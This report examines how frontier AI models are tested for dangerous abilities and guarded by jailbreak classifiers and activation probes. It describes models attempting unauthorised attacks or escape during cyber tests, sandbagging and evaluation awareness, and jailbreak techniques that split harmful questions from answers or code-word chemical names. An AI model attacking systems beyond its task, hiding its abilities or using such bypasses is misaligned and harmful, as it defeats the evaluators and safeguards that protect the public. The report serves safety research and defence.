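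Other testers have had similar problems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites reports of unauthorised activity during tests by AISI, Anthropic and Meta. One remedy is to isolate the test environment. For Astra, OpenAI used an updated version of ExploitGym that stays offline throughout and does not let the model install new software.

Another remedy is to simulate the whole test environment. AISI had a second AI model simulate the computers and networks that Astra appeared to be attacking, so Astra could not reach a real system. In these simulations, Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than Sol or the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI had found the opposite in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, which gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of those tests and Astra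 never did. The scenarios were different, and Astra's good behaviour in OpenAI's test did not carry over to AISI's. Companies planning cyber tests should assume that the model may try to escape the test environment.

Safer tests are usually less realistic. A real attacker can search the web and download tools, so an offline test may understate how much a model could help one. Biologists accept a similar compromise when they have novices make a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. OpenAI gave Astra web access to make its browser and operating-system tests more realistic, and had experts supervise for safety. Even a contained test can produce something dangerous. OpenAI's tests yielded working attacks on two widely used products, which it had to keep secret until the makers could fix the flaws.

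## What a reassuring test result can and cannot show

When GPT-6 Astra broke into a hardened browser, nobody could doubt that it had the ability. A failed test is much harder to interpret. To get from "the model failed the test" to "the model lacks the ability", a developer has to assume four more things:

- The test covers the threat.
- The testers' elicitation was strong enough.
- The model tried.
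- Tools that appear later will not change the answer.

Someone who was 90% sure of each of the four assumptions, and treated them as independent, would be only about 66% sure that all four held (0.9⁴). If one of them were false, the model might still lack the ability, but the test would no longer be good evidence of that.

It also matters which version of the model failed, since a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. OpenAI separates tests of what a model can do from tests of how robust its safeguards are, and wants evaluators to specify in their reports which claim they tested.

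### Whether the test covers the threat

Testers can check only for dangers they have thought of, and only in the version of the model they receive. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Testing the model alone can't reveal those risks.

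Some tests are too easy to show the limit of a model's ability. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit quickly. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still judged, partly from past trends and a little information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

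Developers can argue that a test doesn't have to cover every route to harm if all the routes share a necessary step. If nobody can build a certain weapon without solving one design problem, a model's failure on that problem is more reassuring than its failure on ten optional ones. This argument holds as long as users can't complete the necessary step without the model. A model that can't help with laboratory work could still help someone who already has laboratory skills with other steps.

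### What 20 failures rule out

Suppose testers give a model 20 independent attempts to break into a server, and every attempt fails. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A model that succeeds about one time in seven could still fail 20 attempts in a row. When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a rough upper limit on the model's success rate, which is 15% for 20 attempts and 1% for 300. Testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of one in a thousand.

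An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that 20 attempts all fail | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 5% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 82% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 10% |

If an attack succeeds 0.1% of the time, a test of 20 attempts would almost always record no successes, but an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would probably get in. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the AI Security Institute's simulated network cost about $50. At that price, 1,000 attempts would cost about $50,000, which a serious criminal group could afford.

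These figures are accurate only if the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. If the model fails because it doesn't understand one part of the server, it may fail for the same reason on the thousandth attempt, so the attacker's real chances would be lower than those in the table. In that case, 20 attempts on one server also provide less evidence about other servers. One attempt on each of 20 different servers would show more about the range of servers the model can attack successfully, but less about whether repeated attempts on the same server eventually work.

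Repetition also helps some attackers more than others. An intruder can usually use software to check at once whether an attempt worked. A weapons team might need months to find out that one of the model's designs was useless, so it could not test a thousand. The developer may also notice someone making thousands of suspicious requests, unless the attacker spreads them over many accounts or has stolen the model's weights.

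### Stronger elicitation and later tools

More attempts do not help much if the testers use the wrong methods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) cites research in which intervening inside a model revealed dangerous abilities that testers had missed entirely when they could only send prompts and read the answers. The paper also notes that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to build their own scaffolding or repeat failed tests.

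Testers often have advantages that criminals lack, such as the target's source code and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If a team with both fails, an ordinary criminal probably will too. The team's failure is weaker evidence about what a hostile government with its own AI researchers could do. Thousands of users with months to experiment may also find a technique that a small expert team missed in two weeks.

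Some of those users will also have tools that did not exist when the test took place. A developer can treat a reassuring result as temporary and test the same model again when better scaffolding appears. If the new result is not reassuring, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model, unless it has published the weights.

### Whether the model tried

Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, is separate from evaluation awareness, which means recognising that a task is a test. A model might recognise a test and do its best anyway, or underperform on every hacking task without knowing which ones are tests. Evaluation awareness alone is mostly a problem for tests of behaviour, since a model may be honest only when it thinks someone is checking. It becomes a problem for capability tests if the model also has a reason to hide what it can do.

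OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected when told to. This does not show that Astra underperforms without such instructions. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. Still, if a model can underperform without being detected, finding no sign of underperformance is weak evidence that it tried its best.

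Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists for this argument include that these capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes. In its scaling policy, Anthropic also declines to guarantee that it will always meet its own standard for misalignment, because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

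There are good reasons to doubt that current models are hiding large, general abilities. Developers train models for programming and research, and their staff use them for this work every day. A model that wrote excellent security software but failed easy hacking tests would look suspicious. Developers can also train a copy of the model on similar tasks, rewarding correct answers, and see whether its score suddenly jumps. Both checks work less well for narrow abilities that nobody uses in ordinary work, including some of the biological abilities that worry developers most.

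### The judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which applies to models that could replace a world-leading specialist in making a novel weapon. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence from Anthropic's system card. People used the model to work on demanding scientific problems, and graders scored their reports. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and another rare earths.

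The model saved time. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of the 16 in the other scenario, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. The estimate for reports made with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", including a tendency to overestimate how new minor variations were.

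Anthropic's conclusion seems right on this evidence, because a team recruits a world-leading specialist largely for judgment, and the model's judgment was poor. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision and thought there was only a small chance that such a modest improvement had taken the model over the threshold.

Mowshowitz was less satisfied with the method, because Anthropic had not made clear what higher score would have counted as crossing the threshold. Each new model can therefore score a little better and still fall short. He expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, causing a sudden jump in ability, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

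The details of the exercise support his doubt. Teams reported significant problems with the software around the model, which the model itself did not necessarily cause, so better software might have raised some scores. A tool that was good at rejecting shallow ideas might also improve the results without any change to the model, because it would address the weakness that kept feasibility low. Repeated tests with the old tools would give little warning of such an improvement.

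Anthropic could answer the complaint about scores by publishing in advance which results would trigger extra protections, such as any two reports reaching 5 out of 10. Outsiders could then tell whether it had changed the threshold after seeing the results. A published threshold would not predict a sudden jump, but it would leave less room for argument if one occurred.

### Low risk because the models are limited

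In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the methods used would detect the risk if it were higher.

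Whether the risk stays low depends largely on why it is low now. Safeguards that work well might keep it low as models improve. If it is low because models are not yet good enough at sabotage, it will probably rise as they get better, unless the safeguards improve too. Under Anthropic's policy, the argument for safety may "rely heavily on capability limitations" when the risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects to need other evidence, such as results from monitoring or signs that the model has no tendency to deceive. METR's review suggests that in July this other evidence was not yet strong enough by itself to support the conclusion that the risk was low.

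By the time METR published the review on 20 October, Anthropic had already finished a newer model, Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was still low with Mythos 5.2. The July conclusion can't establish this, because it was about a less capable model.

In May, METR (2026) had also judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low", and expected the company to revise the public version. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic was using at the time. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated the acceleration of AI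 research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. He objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research.

### What outside evaluators need

METR based its October review only on Anthropic's internal report. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. For the November review, METR also received extensive private data. A reviewer's agreement is stronger evidence when the reviewer has seen more, so readers need to know what access the reviewer had.

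Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. They then combine the first two into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of its safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk new model |
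| AL2 | Grey-box: see some of the model's internal workings and train it further on chosen data | Substantial, such as how the company ran its own tests and how large they were | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: examine and change the internal workings in full | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and transcripts | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

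Deeper access would help evaluators check several of the assumptions behind a reassuring result. With grey-box access, they can see the probability a model assigns to each possible next token. This can reveal a rare dangerous answer that 20 ordinary attempts would probably miss. Evaluators can also train the model to show an ability it might be hiding. Transcripts of the company's own tests can show whether the model failed because the task was too hard or because a tool broke.

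Evaluators often have little time. The European code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR (2026) had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on past trends and on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic also had a chance to edit METR's summary. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, which is generous access but still counts as black-box in this scheme.

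Companies have reasons to limit access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets, work out details of a model's design from its internal data, or misuse a version without safeguards. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time, and a longer evaluation can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site document rooms. Evaluators can also study a model's internal workings through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. These methods seem well worth the effort when a company is using the evaluation to justify releasing a much more capable model.

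OpenAI has begun to bring outside evaluators into the company. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's alignment tests. This work could help establish whether models are hiding abilities, but it is less likely to show whether OpenAI's biology and cyber tests cover the right threats.

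In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the actual terms were much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

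The restrictions on conversation are a serious weakness. An engineer might mention that a test environment kept crashing, or that a newer version of the model had solved the task last week, and an evaluator might not know to ask about either. Even if an employee did mention something like this, Apollo could not publish it unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

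Confidentiality can prevent readers from checking an assessment's conclusions. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, a reasonable concern in a report about speeding up AI research. The report does list the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

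Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. For a capability test, a useful claim would name the task, the tools and the number of attempts. An evaluator with enough time and access could disprove the claim "With these tools, the model succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts", but would find little to test in "Mythos 5.2 is safe".

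## Tools that flag risky outputs

When a model has a dangerous ability, as GPT-6 Astra does in hacking, its developer has to argue that users won't get dangerous help from it. Much of that argument depends on classifiers. Refusal training alone has been a weak defence. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that a Claude model with refusal training but no classifiers blocked only 14% of a set of jailbreaks. Newer models do better, and OpenAI reports that Astra is much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, but it still puts classifiers around Astra.

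Developers trained the oldest classifiers by labelling thousands of messages according to a written policy. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, the classifier inferred the policy from these labels without processing its text. In 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, an early language model for checking both users' messages and an AI's replies. Developers now have four main designs, which they often combine.

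| Design | What it examines | When it can intervene | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The user's message | Before the model answers | An attacker can hide the request in pieces or in code |
| Output classifier | The answer, as the model writes it | Partway through the answer | A coded answer can look harmless without the question |
| Policy-reading model | Any text, together with a written policy | Before or after the user gets the answer | It is slow and expensive |
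| Activation probe | The main model's internal activity | At any token | It does worse on kinds of input missing from its training |

### Checking the request and the answer

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers began as an input classifier and an output classifier, both language models that Sharma and colleagues had fine-tuned. The input classifier processes the whole message at once, inside a template that describes the task, and predicts the next token as its verdict. If the score for "harmful" is above the cut-off, the system blocks the message. The researchers also trained this classifier to block messages that try to set up a code for the reply, since a coded reply could get past the output classifier.

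After every token, the output classifier scores how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, based on the text so far. As soon as one score passes the cut-off, the system stops the answer. This design lets chatbot users see a reply while the model is still writing it, as they expect, but they may read something harmful before the stop. To measure this, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreaks. If the output classifier had blocked an answer, they cut it at the token where the classifier would have intervened. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of the total, the shortened answer was still harmful.

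Stopping an output is final, so a single high score matters more than the average. During training, the researchers therefore first judged the classifier on its score at each token, which made learning stable, and then gradually shifted to judging it on its highest score so far.

### Making the training examples

Real requests for help with chemical weapons are rare, so Anthropic has a language model write most of the examples. It starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A version of Claude without refusal training writes questions on each subject on the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals.

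The researchers then vary the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks, and they add large collections of harmless messages from contractors, not from Claude's users. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add it to the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for real cases.

Invented examples may not resemble what people actually write. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for the AI company Reflection AI on both synthetic and real conversations, and found the real ones harder to classify. They also had a language model divide each conversation into chunks and label each chunk separately, because one label for a whole conversation can be wrong about part of it. For example, if a user asks for an attack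 and the model refuses, the request is harmful but the reply is harmless. Classifiers trained on chunk labels were better at finding where the harm was, but labels for whole conversations worked better for deciding whether there was any.

### Choosing a cut-off

Lowering a classifier's cut-off catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues first decided how many extra refusals they would accept. They allowed an increase of up to half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat (a collection of real chatbot logs), up to 5% on single WildChat messages, and an increase of up to five points on a benchmark of harmless questions that models tend to refuse. They then tried many pairs of cut-offs for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

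Google DeepMind instead weighted each kind of error. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. False alarms on ordinary traffic weigh so much because ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks. The weights are still a judgement about whose inconvenience matters, and a company more worried about attacks could choose different ones and get a different classifier from the same training.

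### What the first version achieved

The 2025 results come from two separate systems. The first was a prototype. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 outsiders to attack it through a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws, and about 183 actively took part. The bounty offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all questions in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

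Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this, based on usage logs, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The most successful participant got six answers with detail similar to an unguarded model's, counting all of their reports together. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released it.

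The improved system was practical. It covered only chemical weapons and used smaller models as classifiers. It blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreaks, compared with 14% without classifiers. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, it refused about 19 more, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Most of the text it processed was input, with an average of about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens per exchange. The red-teamers had not attacked this version, so the strongest human testing results are for a different system from the one with the lowest running cost.

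Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that participants in a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers had found one universal jailbreak. That bug bounty was presumably a different contest from the one in the 2025 paper.

### Attacks that split the question from the answer

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two ways to defeat the pair of classifiers. An attacker could scatter a harmful question through long computer code, a few words at a time, and ask the model to assemble and answer it. Or the attacker could tell the model to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with innocent words such as "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had no access to the question.

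These attacks also make the model less useful. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%, but it scored only 32% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's performance even less.

The researchers solved this with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the question. It used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers. To offset the increase, they screened traffic first with a classifier that needed less compute, so the exchange classifier had to check only about a tenth of it. They then looked for a method that would use even less compute.

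### Reading the model's own activity

While a language model processes text, it represents each token as long lists of numbers, called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers as its input. In its simplest form, the linear probe, it multiplies every number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

probability of harm = σ(w · x + b)

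Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds only this calculation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it takes about 377,000 operations per token for a mid-sized open model. A small separate language model would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

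A probe that reacted to every token separately would raise many false alarms, so the researchers trained theirs on averages over 16 tokens. For example, if 15 tokens each score −4 before conversion to a probability and one stray token scores 8, the stray token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average score of all 16 is −3.25, which gives about 4%.

A second problem in training was that each label covered an entire exchange. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless paragraph, then one can turn to chemistry homework and the other to building a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a harm score of 50% on the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe could then score the opening low with little penalty, but it was heavily penalised for a confident false alarm anywhere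 in a harmless exchange.

### The 2026 system

In the final version, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a language model trained as an exchange classifier. The system then combines both scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. In a month of real traffic from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. According to Anthropic, the system adds roughly 1% to the computation required.

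Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by how often human attackers found a high-risk vulnerability. They defined this as an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
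| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 28 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and convincing. The gain in robustness is less certain, because it is based on attackers finding only one vulnerability in about 1,736 hours. At the old pair's rate, they would be expected to find between three and four in 198,000 attempts, but if the attempts were independent, they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed between rounds. The new system is probably more robust than the old pair, but the data can't show that it is more robust than the exchange classifier alone.

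Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. It compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The drop is only about a third when the baseline is the old pair as rebuilt by Cunningham and colleagues, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has since used probes in Gemini. Unlike Anthropic's, these probes check only the user's input. The researchers' main difficulty was handling long prompts. Gemini accepts up to a million tokens, and training on prompts that long cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so they wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

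A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts, because a few harmful sentences hardly change the average of a million tokens. A probe that kept only the highest scores missed none of the long attacks but wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, because a very long prompt offers many chances for a stray high score. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

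They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model prompted to do the same job at more than 10,000 times the cost.

| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a harmless coding prompt | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags a harmless security question | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses an attack in a short prompt | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses an attack that builds up over several messages | 26% | 14% |
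| Misses a known jailbreak | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses a request that another model has rewritten as a story | 42% | 21% |

Neither tool is always better, so it makes sense to use both. The combined system allows requests that the probe scores low, flags those it scores high, and sends the rest to Gemini to decide. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini produced fewer weighted errors than either tool alone, though the uncertainty was large.

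### Models that apply a written policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, takes its policy as part of its input, whereas a probe or a trained classifier has its policy built into its weights. A developer supplies the policy and the text to be judged, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. A video game forum could therefore change its policy on posts about cheating without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) provides ready-made policies for protecting teenagers.

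OpenAI developed the method from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. A traditional classifier would have to be retrained after each adjustment.

The flexibility reduces accuracy and raises computing costs. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better on complex risks. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that their trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than a larger Claude model they had only prompted. Safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of all computing power in some of OpenAI's launches. For subjects such as biology, OpenAI therefore runs a small, fast classifier first to find the relevant messages and uses Safety Reasoner only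 on those.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose a company handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 95%, so it catches 95 of the harmful exchanges. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, so it also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 95 ÷ 10,095, or about 0.9%. Precision is this low, even though the classifier makes very few mistakes, because there are about 100,000 harmless exchanges for each harmful one.

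Now suppose the company sends every flag to a second classifier, which keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 86 true flags and 100 false ones, so precision is 46%. Recall falls slightly, since the company now catches about 86 harmful exchanges instead of 95.

| Set-up | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
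| Second classifier keeps 1% of false flags | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| Second classifier keeps 20% of false flags | 86 | 2,000 | 4% |

If the company measured the 90% and the 1% on ordinary traffic, the calculation assumes that the two classifiers make independent errors within each group. That is, a flag from the first classifier must not change the chance of a flag from the second, either among harmless exchanges or among harmful ones. This is doubtful for harmless exchanges, because many of the 10,000 false flags will be questions about toxins or explosives from students and safety officers, which the second classifier could easily flag too. If it flagged 20% of the 10,000, precision would fall to 4%. The company can avoid the assumption by measuring the second classifier only on exchanges that the first has flagged.

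Combining two different kinds of tool should help. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a language model agreed less closely than those of two language models, which is partly why pairing a probe with a language model worked so well. They measured this on jailbreak attempts, though, so this finding is better evidence about missed attacks than about false alarms.

The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's figures. A system that refuses 0.05% of traffic would refuse 5,000 of the 10 million exchanges. If 100 of the 10 million were harmful and the system caught them all, its precision would be 2%. Anthropic can't calculate the system's true precision or recall without knowing how many exchanges are harmful, including those nobody noticed.

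### After a flag

Precision should influence what a company does with a flag. If a flag only stops one answer, a company can tolerate many false flags, because each is a minor nuisance for an innocent user. At a precision of 46%, closing every flagged account would punish more innocent people than guilty ones. OpenAI has an intermediate option for Astra, which it trained to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk.

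*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that can run a probe in two ways. The model can wait for the probe's score before generating the next token, which slows the answer but lets the system stop it at that point. The probe can also run alongside the model without slowing the answer, but the user may then see some of the text before anyone acts. An operator who makes the model wait also has to decide what happens if the probe takes too long. "Fail-open" lets the answer continue without a check, and "fail-closed" stops it. A company worried about biological weapons would presumably choose to fail closed, and would then have to accept that a fault in the probe could interrupt the service for everyone.

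The mechanism that acts on the flag can also fail. In the 2025 bug bounty, the output classifier correctly flagged the model's answers to one participant, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag, so the participant appeared to have a universal jailbreak.

### Attackers who adapt

Developers can run a fixed set of jailbreaks on every new version of a model. But this only measures resistance to attacks written earlier, often against a different defence, and real attackers change their method when it fails. Sharma and colleagues' results varied widely between sets of attacks. Without classifiers, about 14% of a sample of attacks from the bug bounty succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while 86% of the automated set succeeded against a newer version of the same model. The standards for success differed, and many bounty participants had altered the questions so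 much to get past the classifiers that the answers were no longer very harmful. A figure such as "95% blocked" therefore depends on the attacks used as well as the classifier.

Google's results show the same weakness. The selected probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, but 42% of requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini rewrote them in a single step, without feedback from the probe. An attacker who could see which stories failed might do better, although Kramár and colleagues found that a more complicated method that used feedback to refine its attacks was not much more effective. They concluded that their techniques do little to stop adaptive attacks, and cited *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which found that such attacks get past most existing defences.

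Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded against Reflection AI's model and found that their probe would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had never faced the probe, so had no reason to avoid it. Even so, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours in the test. An attacker who knew about the probe could start with those attacks.

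OpenAI's tests of Astra partly address this problem. Half of the jailbreaks in the fixed set came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. In other tests, attackers could respond to Astra's answers over several turns, and Astra passed only if it resisted all of a set number of attempts. OpenAI ran these tests without Astra's classifiers, so they measure only one layer of the defence.

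Bug bounties bring in people who have time, a financial incentive and ideas the developer has not had. They also test the whole system, which is how Anthropic learned of its 128-token error, and can reveal problems with the scoring. The most successful participants in 2025 mostly rephrased the questions until they were nearly harmless, or got very long answers that happened to contain enough of the right terms. Sharma and colleagues concluded that their grading method was a weaker point than the classifiers.

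Bounty participants are only a sample of possible attackers. They could collect their payment once they got answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to continue, and a state weapons programme would not apply to take part. When Cunningham and colleagues tested a low-compute classifier in front of an exchange classifier, no bounty participant found a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the bounty found some with considerable effort and automated tools. Reports that no universal jailbreak was found should therefore always include the number of hours spent searching and a description of who searched.

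In its safety framework, Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" for common chemical and biological threats. Checking that promise requires equally skilled attackers on both systems, and the 2026 comparison shows that there may be few successful attacks to count. Anthropic also aims to make its own red team better at finding jailbreaks than all of its bounty participants combined, which would let it repeat the comparison more often.

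### Counting the harmless requests

A classifier that blocked everything would stop every jailbreak, so developers have to measure how often a classifier blocks harmless requests as well as how well it resists jailbreaks. The most direct way to measure over-blocking is to run the classifier on real traffic without letting it block anything, as Anthropic did for its 0.05% figure. That figure counts all flags, including any correct ones, so the rate of wrongful refusals would be slightly lower.

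An average refusal rate over all traffic can hide a much higher rate for a small group. If 10 million exchanges included 100,000 chemistry questions, and all 5,000 refusals fell on those questions, the overall rate would be only 0.05%, but chemists would be refused 5% of the time. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers refused more often on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Google's probe was almost ten times as likely to flag a harmless security question as a harmless coding prompt. Developers should report results for these groups separately, since they include many of the people who would use a capable model for research or defence.

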